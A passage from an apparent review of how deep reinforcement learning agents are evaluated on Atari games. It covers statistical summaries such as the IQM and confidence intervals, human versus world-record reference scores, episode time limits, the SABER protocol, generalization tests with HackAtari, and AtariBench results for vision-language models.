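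The paper's own controlled test shows how much results can vary between single runs. On ten games, Pham and colleagues compared OPR with the same PPO agent without OPR's extra reward, using matching seeds. OPR's median was 4.0 percentage points higher with the first seed, 43.2 lower with the second and 51.1 higher with the third. The average difference is +4.0 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −113 to +121 by the formula above. OPR's median alone had a standard deviation of 33.6 points between seeds. If this shrinks with the square root of the number of games, it would be about 15 points for 49 games, nearly twice OPR's lead of 8.4 points over SIL in the main table.

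Pham and colleagues say that their main result comes from one seed and describe OPR's performance as highly variable. They cite Agarwal and colleagues to support using the median as the main measure, although that paper recommends the IQM. Pham and colleagues also report the IQM and the optimality gap, and OPR leads on both.

*MHWA* follows the recommendations more closely in its main comparison. It reports an IQM of 0.884 with a 95% interval of 0.736 to 1.031, against 0.529 (0.459 to 0.602) for the small version of JOWA that it retrained. Both agents have only three runs per game, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Widening them to allow for this gives about 0.70 to 1.06 and 0.44 to 0.62. These still don't overlap, so the new agent's lead is unlikely to be luck. The larger JOWA's published score of 0.833 has no interval, but it lies well inside MHWA's, and the paper reasonably calls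 the two "numerically comparable". Its comparisons between variants of its own design have no intervals, even though some scores are as close as 0.564 and 0.558.

A paper can also report intervals for everything and still leave the ranking open. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) tests its agent, RL-D², and several older ones on 56 games with three runs each. RL-D² is first by the mean, the median and the IQM. Further down the list, the order depends on the measure:

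| Agent | IQM (95% interval) | Mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 3.17 (3.08–3.23) | 16.55 (16.07–17.07) |
| IMPALA-Macro | 2.69 (2.66–2.71) | 18.01 (17.88–18.15) |
| PPO | 1.90 (1.88–1.91) | 4.47 (4.39–4.54) |
| R2D2 | 1.55 (1.54–1.56) | 6.31 (6.20–6.41) |

IMPALA-Macro has a higher mean than IMPALA but a lower IQM, and the intervals don't overlap in either case. The same happens with R2D2 and PPO. More runs would not settle these disagreements, because the mean and the IQM summarize the scores differently. IMPALA-Macro presumably scores much higher in a few games, and IMPALA does better in the middle of the range.

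### What an interval over runs leaves out

The standard interval shows only how much the summary score would change if the researchers trained the same agents again on the same games, though readers can easily take it to mean more.

A confidence interval for the interquartile mean (IQM) doesn't describe how much individual runs differ. With more runs, the interval's width shrinks towards zero, even though the agent's results vary as much from run to run as before. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that papers should report this spread separately. Someone who can train a robot only once cares more about how badly a run can go than about the average of a hundred runs.

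The standard deviation is not always a good substitute. In one of Tanaka and Mahmood's control tasks, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of PPO's runs failed and most of the others succeeded, but the range within one standard deviation of the average didn't include the failures. They prefer the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores so that tasks are comparable. They also suggest drawing the learning curves of the actual runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, because an average curve can follow a path that no single run took.

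They trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of the five Atari-5 games, with sticky actions. The table gives averages over the five games, and each run's performance is its average over the whole of training, as a percentage of the range:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 11.1 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 17.4 |
| Rainbow | 48.8 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 14.3 |

Rainbow performs far better than DQN but is hardly more consistent across runs. Its near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones, so a single run of each agent would usually have ranked them correctly on these games. Researchers need more runs to detect smaller differences, and few new agents improve on their predecessors as much as Rainbow improved on DQN. Estimating the percentiles also takes many runs, which Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge as a limitation. With five runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles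 are little more than the worst and best results.

The interval also assumes a fixed set of games, although rankings can change with the games. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues resample games as well as runs. The resulting interval estimates how results might vary with a different selection of similar games, and it is usually much wider. Pham and colleagues have only one run per game, so they can get an interval only from differences between games. They report a median per-game difference between OPR and SIL of +1.0 points, with an interval from −57 to +25. This kind of interval assumes that the games are a random sample of those a reader cares about. That was roughly true of the 50 test games that Bellemare and colleagues drew, but not of sets that researchers chose for their difficulty or because earlier papers had used them.

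Hyperparameters are another source of uncertainty that resampling runs doesn't capture. Omi and colleagues found that after tuning, IQL, a method for learning from recordings, overtook BCQ, an older method, on both the IQM and the optimality gap. The comparison covered 49 sets of recordings from control tasks other than Atari. The earlier ranking had also used robust summaries, but these accurately summarised the results of badly tuned agents.

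### The games that the IQM drops

The unsolved problems are often in the bottom quarter of scores. On the full set of 57 games, the IQM leaves out about 14 games' worth of runs at the lower end, twice as many games as the hard-exploration set contains. An agent could make the first real progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall without changing its IQM, as long as its scores on those games stayed in the bottom quarter.

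Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) use the mean partly for this reason in *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking. They argue that anyone looking for an algorithm that works reliably on every problem needs a measure that includes the worst results. On Atari, the mean is only a partial solution because it includes the low scores but very high ones outweigh them. In the example with eight scores, raising the lowest from 0 to 0.1 increases the mean by 0.6% but reduces the optimality gap by 2.6%.

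Agarwal and colleagues address this more directly in another appendix, where they report performance on the bottom 25% of scores separately. In the example, this would be the average of 0 and 0.1, or 0.05. The left end of a performance profile shows the same scores. Researchers who work on exploration have good reason to report one of these alongside the IQM, but the IQM may be enough to show a general improvement in learning speed.

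### Castro's case for looking at each game

Castro objects to ranking agents by any aggregate score. He argues that researchers use Atari games in the hope that their techniques will help with practical problems, since nobody needs a better Atari player. Applying a technique to a new problem requires some understanding of when and why it works, and a single score for the whole benchmark provides very little of that. The ranking may also depend on the hyperparameters, the length of training and the games used.

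He therefore asks researchers to analyse results game by game and to test hypotheses instead of claiming superiority. They can check which games the agent improved in, whether those games have something in common, whether earlier papers found a similar pattern, and whether the pattern holds when the hyperparameters change. An agent that improves in ten games with rare rewards and gets worse in ten fast shooting games may have the same IQM as before, but other researchers would learn something useful from the pattern.

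The ALE is still useful for studying algorithms, even though many researchers regard it as saturated because the best agents' scores leave little room for improvement. For Castro, saturation matters only if the goal is a higher score. Reviewers and readers know the games well, so they can judge whether an explanation is plausible. Researchers have also built versions that hide parts of the screen, give the agent a list of objects instead of an image, or add a second player, which let them change one aspect of a familiar problem and see how the agent responds.

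The main difficulty with this approach is that some differences will be significant by chance. If two agents are identical, testing them separately on 57 games at the usual 5% level will produce about three significant differences on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. "Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends correcting for this, for instance by requiring stronger evidence from each test when there are many. Such corrections make real differences harder to detect, and with five runs per game researchers can already detect only large ones. Researchers could easily see a pattern in a few games that differ by chance and invent an explanation for it. Castro's advice to start from hypotheses reduces this risk if researchers state them before seeing the scores.

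### How many runs a reliable ranking needs

Jordan and colleagues accept that benchmarks can identify the better algorithm in principle, but argue that doing so reliably usually takes too much computation. They tested this on 14 classic problems that need little computing time, such as balancing a pole. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each problem and treated the results as the true values. Then they simulated 1,000 evaluations at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and problem, and checked how often the bootstrap intervals were wrong.

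When all problems counted equally, the intervals needed somewhere between 50 and 100 runs to meet their stated error rate. Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on them with fewer than 100 runs. They also tried a weighting designed so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights favoured it. This weighting produced wider intervals, and identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more unless one was clearly ahead on every problem.

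Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs are enough, but their test was less demanding. They checked the interval for one agent at a time, whereas Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. This forced Jordan and colleagues to use much more extreme percentiles, which are harder to estimate from few runs. They also averaged scores without trimming. The threshold of 100 therefore doesn't apply directly to an IQM on Atari, but in both studies, three runs were too few for trustworthy intervals.

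Running an agent 100 times on each game in the full Atari benchmark would be impractical for almost everyone. At 2 to 3.5 days per run, the 57 games would take 31 to 55 years per agent on one graphics processor. Atari 100k is more manageable, at 5,200 to 10,400 processor-hours per agent.

They also argue that even a perfect ranking shows only which algorithm did better. They want more *scientific testing*, their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of the 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% included benchmark comparisons and 35% included such experiments.

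Their own example uses a small grid of four rooms with two goals, a nearer one worth 5 points and a farther one worth 10. They asked whether methods for encouraging exploration improve an agent's decisions everywhere, or only in the places it usually visits. Agents that sometimes started from rarely visited squares improved over a larger part of the grid. None came close to the best possible values, which the agents' final scores alone would not have shown. The grid is so small that 100 runs of each method take very little computation.

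Benchmarks are still needed, because a result from a four-room grid may not hold for a neural network that plays Atari. Jordan and colleagues would also keep them, to check that an idea still works on a larger scale, but with weaker claims and no need for a precise ranking. For researchers who can do only one long run, they suggest experiments within that run, such as saving the agent partway through, changing its exploration method for a short time and then restoring the saved version.

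### Why a compact summary is still useful

The best argument for an aggregate score is that it combines weak evidence from many games, so it can detect an improvement too small to be significant in any one of them. Suppose two agents have five runs each per game, and scores are scaled to have the same standard deviation in every game. In a single game, one agent has to lead by about 1.5 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. If it has the same lead in all 57 games, a lead of about 0.16 standard deviations is enough for the average difference to be significant.

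Choosing a summary in advance also makes it harder for researchers to select favourable results. If they discuss only individual games, they can pick the few in which the new agent did well. Readers comparing a dozen agents can't reasonably work through several hundred game scores, so without a summary they will form an overall impression less carefully.

The two approaches are easy to combine. Castro helped propose the IQM for Atari in 2021, and he later recommended focusing less on aggregate performance, but did not suggest that researchers stop reporting it. His comparison of DQN and Rainbow shows an IQM with a bootstrap interval beside the results for each game. Once the agents are trained, publishing the score of every run takes almost no extra work, and it lets readers calculate a different summary or use a different set of games.

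## Claims of human-level and superhuman play

The summaries in the previous section all combine human-normalised scores, so they depend on how well the reference human played. In the 2015 DQN paper, the reference human was a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at 60 frames a second and without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. The tester's average score over these episodes counts as 100%.

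These conditions gave the tester and the agent similar information but very different amounts of practice. DQN trained for 38.6 days of game time on each game, more than 460 times as long as the tester. An agent that scores 100% therefore plays as well as a skilled person who has practiced the game for about two hours.

The DQN team also defined "human-level" as at least 75% of the tester's score. DQN met this threshold in 29 of 49 games, but in six of those 29 it scored less than the tester.

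### Two tests, two sets of reference scores

The second set of reference scores comes from a test with human starts. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) introduced Gorila, a version of DQN in which 100 copies of the agent play and learn in parallel, in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To test how well agents coped with unfamiliar positions, they started the agent from 100 positions per game taken from a human professional's play. An episode ended at game over or after 30 minutes, including the time the human had already played. They also ran DQN's original test, with no-op starts and a five-minute limit, and reported separate random and human scores for each test.

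For Atlantis, a shooting game, the random and human scores are 12,850 and 29,028 with no-op starts, and 13,463 and 26,575 with human starts. An agent with 843,372 points then gets one of two percentages:

no-op starts: 100 × (843,372 − 12,850) / (29,028 − 12,850) ≈ 5,134%

human starts: 100 × (843,372 − 13,463) / (26,575 − 13,463) ≈ 6,329%

The difference of nearly 1,200 percentage points would change the agent's mean over 57 games by 21 points.

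Published scores for Rainbow show the same effect. With no-op starts, it scores 826,660 points in Atlantis, which *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) converts to 5,030%. With human starts, *Observe and Look Further* lists 814,684 points, or 6,111% when using the reference scores for human starts. Rainbow's raw score is slightly lower with human starts, but its normalized score is more than 1,000 percentage points higher.

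DQN did much worse with human starts. According to the percentages reported by Nair and colleagues, it reached at least 75% of the human score in 19 games, down from 29, and did worse than random play in seven. In Asterix, it fell from 70% to −0.5%.

For Video Pinball, where random play outscores the human, *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) divides by the absolute value of the difference between the human and random scores. Better agents therefore still get higher percentages, but the reference human gets −100%.

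Even when a paper specifies no-op starts, it may be unclear which human scores it used, because two lists exist for that test. The list now in common use differs from the one that Nair and colleagues printed beside DQN's results. The next table compares DQN's no-op scores with both lists, using the same random scores throughout.

| Game | DQN | Human, 2015 list | DQN as a percentage | Human, common list | DQN as a percentage |
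|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 3,359 | 1,496 | 246% | 742 | 604% |
| Beam Rider | 6,846 | 5,775 | 120% | 16,927 | 39% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 15,693 | 13% | 6,952 | 30% |
| Name This Game | 7,257 | 4,076 | 278% | 8,049 | 86% |

Whether DQN beat the human in Beam Rider and Name This Game depends on which list of human reference scores is used. A citation isn't enough to tell which list a paper used. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) cites the 2015 DQN paper for its reference scores, but its human score for Breakout is 30.5, as in the common list. DQN's published result of 1,327% in that game is based on a human score of 31.8. Papers should therefore include the reference scores they used.

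### How long an episode may last

The human tester and DQN played for at most five minutes at a time, while Rainbow and most later agents get 30 minutes. In Atlantis a good agent hardly ever dies, so its score grows with the time available. Rainbow's 826,660 points are 9.6 times DQN's 85,950, but Rainbow had six times as long. If both agents played until the limit, Rainbow scored only 1.6 times as fast.

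*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) points out that the time limit can also hide differences between agents. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, Rainbow and two other strong agents have almost the same published scores because they all play until time runs out. The limit can also lead to errors. The PPO paper reports 2,311,815 points in Atlantis, which Toromanoff and colleagues consider almost certainly impossible in half an hour, and the C51 paper needed a correction for the same kind of mistake. "An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning" reports an even higher score, 3,670,700, for its own agent. Readers can't tell whether that agent played better or just longer unless they know its time limit.

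A longer limit can also make caution pay better than risk, as in Demon Attack. Go-Explore's limit of 400,000 frames allows 111 minutes of play instead of the usual 30. Take two invented strategies for a shooting game. A risky player earns 1,000 points a minute and survives for 20 minutes on average, while a cautious one earns 500 a minute and survives for 200. If the danger is constant throughout the game, the expected score is

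points per minute × m × (1 − e^(−T/m))

where *m* is the average survival time without a limit and *T* is the limit, both in minutes.

| Time limit | Risky player | Cautious player |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4,400 | 2,500 |
| 30 minutes | 15,500 | 13,900 |
| 111 minutes | 19,900 | 42,600 |
| none | 20,000 | 100,000 |

The risky player wins under the usual limit and scores less than half as much under Go-Explore's limit. With a discount of 0.99, an agent looks only about seven seconds ahead, so it can't plan for the end of a half-hour episode. The limit still helps determine which agents look good, because researchers choose settings and publish agents according to the final score.

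### SABER, a protocol without a half-hour limit

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a protocol called SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning). It adopts the main recommendations of the 2018 review and fills the gap that the review had left on playing time:

- sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25
- all 18 actions
- no information about lives
- no practical limit on the length of an episode (100 hours)
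- an end to the episode after five minutes without any reward
- the average score over 100 consecutive training episodes, at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames

The same rules apply in training and testing. The five-minute rule exists because of bugs. In Battle Zone, and less often in Yars' Revenge, the emulator can get stuck in a state where even 20 hours of random actions produce no reward and don't end the game. One such episode could use up a large part of a training run.

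The original ALE had a time limit partly so that an agent couldn't avoid losing at Tennis by refusing to serve. Toromanoff and colleagues reply that agents learn to do nothing in such games even with a limit, and that the limit distorts the scores in all the other games. Under their own rule, each bonus in Bank Heist restarts a five-minute clock. Their agent learned to collect the same bonus again and again, and an agent that does this safely can continue for the full 100 hours.

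Averaging scores over 100 episodes is also impractical when episodes are very long. A 100-hour episode takes 21.6 million frames, so a run of 200 million frames can fit only nine. For the few games where an agent was still scoring after 100 hours, the SABER results list "infinite gameplay" instead of a number.

A game's own counter can also stop a score from rising. In Asterix, the counter returns to zero at one million points, and the ALE reports this to the agent as a loss of a million. An agent that plays almost perfectly therefore finishes with an arbitrary score between zero and a million, and a weaker agent may score higher. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same problem in Video Pinball and Defender. No ordinary reward in the 61 games they tested was below −1,000, so they suggest ignoring any loss of more than 1,000 points.

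### World records as the reference

Toromanoff and colleagues also compared agents with human world records instead of the tester's scores. They took the records for 58 games from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game records, and normalised scores so that random play is 0% and the record is 100%. They had to estimate the record score for a few games because the site lists a different measure, such as the distance driven in Enduro.

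On the usual scale, where the tester is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow's median of roughly 200% on that scale sounds superhuman, but it becomes 4.2% when the record is the reference. Toromanoff and colleagues then trained Rainbow again under the stricter rules:

| Rainbow's results | Median | Mean | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, 30 minutes | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
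| Retrained, 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Retrained, 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Retrained, no practical limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

With the same 30-minute limit, the median fell by 1.59 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute the drop to sticky actions, the full action set and the lack of life information. Other differences may explain part of it. The original scores come from the best checkpoint, while the new ones come from a different implementation and, for most games, a single run.

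Their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, has a median score of 3.13% without a time limit, 0.30 points above Rainbow's. On 14 games with five runs each, the median had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across runs for both agents. If the full set of games varies as much, the 0.30-point lead, which comes from one run of each agent, is only slightly more than one standard deviation of the difference. The result in Asteroids is more convincing, because Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five runs while Rainbow never did.

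The low scores are partly due to known weaknesses of such agents. In Bowling, reward clipping makes a strike worth no more to the agent than a single pin, so it learns to avoid strikes. In River Raid, a person recognises that a fuel tank is for collecting, but the agent shoots it for the immediate points and soon runs out of fuel.

World records have problems as a reference too. A record is the best game anyone has reported, whereas an agent's score is an average over many games, so an agent as good as the record holder would score less than 100% of the record. A record's difficulty also depends on how many people have tried to beat it. The Assault record is 8,647 points, far below Rainbow's published score of 14,199, while the Video Pinball record is more than 89 million.

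*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* extends the list of records to all 57 games and counts how many records an agent breaks. It argues that a superhuman agent should also learn as fast as people do, and recommends limiting training to 200 million frames. By its calculation, 100 billion frames equal 52.7 years of play, longer than the games had existed when the review appeared. Even 200 million frames last hundreds of times longer than the tester's two hours of practice.

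The choice of reference also affects how agents rank against each other. According to the review, MuZero has a much higher median than GDI-H³ on the tester's scale but a lower one on the record scale. GDI-H³ adjusts how it explores according to what has worked so far. Jiajun Fan, who wrote the review, helped develop it, which is a reason for caution about a scale on which it comes out ahead. Still, the reversal is easy to explain, because a game where the tester did badly can give an agent thousands of percent on the tester's scale but may contribute very little on the record scale.

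### Agent57 and the human reference in every game

*Agent57* (2020) introduced the first agent to beat the human reference score in all 57 games. The agent trains a family of policies, some that explore a great deal and some that mostly collect points, and learns which to use during training. To evaluate the agent, its developers capped each game's score at 100%, the human level, so the mean can reach 100% only if the agent at least matches the human in every game. MuZero has a higher uncapped mean and median, but it does not beat the human in every game.

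Agent57's success in games such as Skiing and Solaris, where earlier agents had done badly, was an advance. How its scores compare with people's depends on which human scores are used as the reference. The percentages below use the human, random and record scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list.

| Game | Agent57 | Tester = 100% | World record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 839,574 | 8,722% | 1,093% |
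| Space Invaders | 48,681 | 3,168% | 7.8% |
| River Raid | 63,319 | 397% | 6.2% |
| Venture | 2,624 | 221% | 6.7% |
| Skiing | −4,203 | 101% | 93% |

In Space Invaders, Agent57 scored about 29 times as much as the tester but less than a tenth of the record. The claim that it beat the tester in all 57 games depends on a small margin in Skiing, where it was ahead by 134 points and its score has a reported spread of ±608. A slightly worse set of Skiing runs would make that claim false, because Agent57 would be ahead in only 56 games, but it would hardly change our view of the agent.

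Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the human reference in every game, and its developers trained it for 90 billion, or about 47 years of play. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, builds on Agent57 and reached the same goal with about 400 million frames, or 77 days. Scores after different amounts of training show how much faster it learns:

| Game | Human reference | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion | MEME, 200 million | MEME, 1 billion |
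|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 3,094 | 252,890 | 41,049 | 83,683 |
| Battle Zone | 37,188 | 19,066 | 868,541 | 733,207 | 776,770 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 2,057 | 283,845 | 68,535 | 51,870 |

After a billion frames, Agent57 was still well below the human score in all three games, while MEME was above the human score in each of them after 200 million. Agent57's final scores in these games are still higher than MEME's. Longer training would not necessarily have closed that gap, because MEME's score in Beam Rider fell between 200 million and a billion frames.

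Other researchers have tried to break human world records instead. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) reports that its method broke 22 records with 200 million frames of training, with a mean human-normalised score of 9,621% and a median of 1,146%. This is the strongest of these results if the goal is to beat the best human players in as many games as possible. But the method left most of the 57 records unbroken, and breaking a record that few people have tried to beat is weak evidence of an agent's skill.

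### The same game with a small change

All these agents played the version of each game they had trained on. Atari cartridges usually contain several versions. In Space Invaders, for instance, a player can choose a mode with moving shields or invisible invaders, and many consoles have a switch that makes a game harder. In 2018, Jesse Farebrother, Marlos Machado and Michael Bowling trained DQN on one combination of mode and difficulty, tested it on others, and found evidence that it had specialised too much in the version it had trained on.

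Two standard remedies for overfitting are to penalise large weights in the network and to switch off random parts of it during training. Both helped DQN learn features that were useful in other versions of a game, and an agent that started from these features needed less practice to learn a new version. DQN's failure was therefore partly due to how people usually trained it. But many of the other versions were harder than the original, so a drop in score didn't necessarily mean that the agent had learned the wrong thing.

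Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by mostly making the games easier. They don't have the games' source code, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. In the modified versions, the cars in Freeway stand still, the monkeys and coconuts in Kangaroo are gone, and the shields in Space Invaders move sideways by one or three pixels.

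In Pong, the computer opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the opponent. HackAtari's version freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so an agent that had learned to follow it should do just as well. Some of the HackAtari researchers had already shown that agents relied on the opponent and got worse when its behaviour changed. Images of which parts of the screen influenced the network had not exposed this, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

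For the main experiment, Blüml and colleagues took agents that had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. They tested these agents on 17 games, each with one to four changed versions, for about 30 changed versions in all. Each agent played 30 episodes per game. Scores fell substantially in the changed versions for every type of agent. On a smaller set of 15 games with one change each, IMPALA, which has a larger network than the others, lost more than half of its score in ten games, and the other standard agents lost more. On the full set, IMPALA's average stayed above the human reference even in the changed games.

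Agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image did better in some cases, since a change of colour doesn't affect them. One type, which uses decision trees to choose its actions, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops, so giving agents a list of objects solves only part of the problem.

About 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134) were tested online on the same 15 pairs of games, with one pair per person. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and the changed version for 15 minutes each as a test. Average scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the changed version had a different maze. Even there, people's scores fell less than the agents' did.

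The comparison probably overstates how well people adapt, because everyone played the changed version last. By then they had practised for up to half an hour, and beginners improve quickly. An agent that already plays well also has less room to improve when a game gets easier. Neither point explains why an agent would lose half its score on an easier game, so the main result still holds.

A defender of the agents can reply that nobody trained them for these changes. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle reliably indicates where the ball is, and the reward does not favor tracking the ball itself. On this view, the agents did exactly what they were trained to do, and the test compares agents that have seen only one version of one game with people who have years of experience with balls, cars and other video games.

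This is a good defence of the training method, and the scores on the original games remain valid, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that such scores show a human-like understanding of the game. The 2015 DQN paper described the task as learning from images in a way that carries over to new situations, and testing an agent on the version it trained on can't show whether it does that. A fairer test would be to train agents on several versions and test them on versions they had not seen. Blüml and colleagues recommend testing on unseen versions, but warn that researchers could tune their agents to HackAtari's changes too.

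### AtariBench and the thirty-second game

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, have no training version in this sense. They play Atari games using general knowledge and written instructions. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 20 games. The model receives the current screen, the rules, and short records of its recent play and of moments when it scored or lost a life. It replies with a brief line of reasoning and up to ten actions, and the game pauses while it generates the reply.

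A run lasts a fixed 30 seconds of game time. If the model loses its last life earlier, a new game begins at once and its points continue to add up. Fu and colleagues first ended runs at game over but abandoned this because the scores varied too much. They compared the two rules using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Game | Rule | Runs | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | game over | 30 | 70.0 | 36.3 |
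| Demon Attack | 30 seconds | 10 | 41.0 | 13.7 |
| Phoenix | game over | 30 | 171.3 | 106.6 |
| Phoenix | 30 seconds | 10 | 198.0 | 86.6 |

The fixed time clearly reduced the variation in Demon Attack. In Phoenix the difference is small enough to be chance with so few runs.

Their second argument is that under the game-over rule, the wording of the instructions affects how cautiously a model plays. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that avoiding hits in Phoenix was the top priority, its average rose from 177.9 to 195.4. That increase is smaller than the standard error of 19.5 in the 30 game-over runs above, so it may be noise. The models' written reasoning doesn't clearly support the argument either, since the new instruction led Gemini 2.5 Flash to mention survival somewhat more often but Gemini 2.5 Pro to mention it half as often. The general point still holds, because in any game where survival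 brings more points, a game-over score measures caution as well as skill.

Strategy still affects scores measured over a fixed 30 seconds. The short window rewards speed, since a model that dies gets a new game and loses little. In the invented example above, the risky player would score about twice as much as the cautious one. The window also leaves out everything that happens later in a game, such as faster levels or running out of fuel in River Raid.

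AtariBench scores can't go in the same table as older scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points in Breakout, or 9% of the tester's score by the usual formula, but the tester had up to ten times as long to play. The length of a run in seconds is also uncertain. Fu and colleagues assume 30 frames a second and repeat each action for three frames, which gives 900 frames per run. At the console's rate of 60 frames a second, those frames would last 15 seconds instead of 30. The models also play without sticky actions, and the written feedback they receive includes when they lose a life.

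In a comparison that avoids these problems, Fu and colleagues ran trained reinforcement learning agents on 16 of the games under the same time limit, also without sticky actions. These agents came first in 14 games, ahead of every vision-language model in the study, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. The comparison fairly shows which kind of system scores more in half a minute, but the reinforcement learning agents had an advantage in practice time because each had trained on the game it played.
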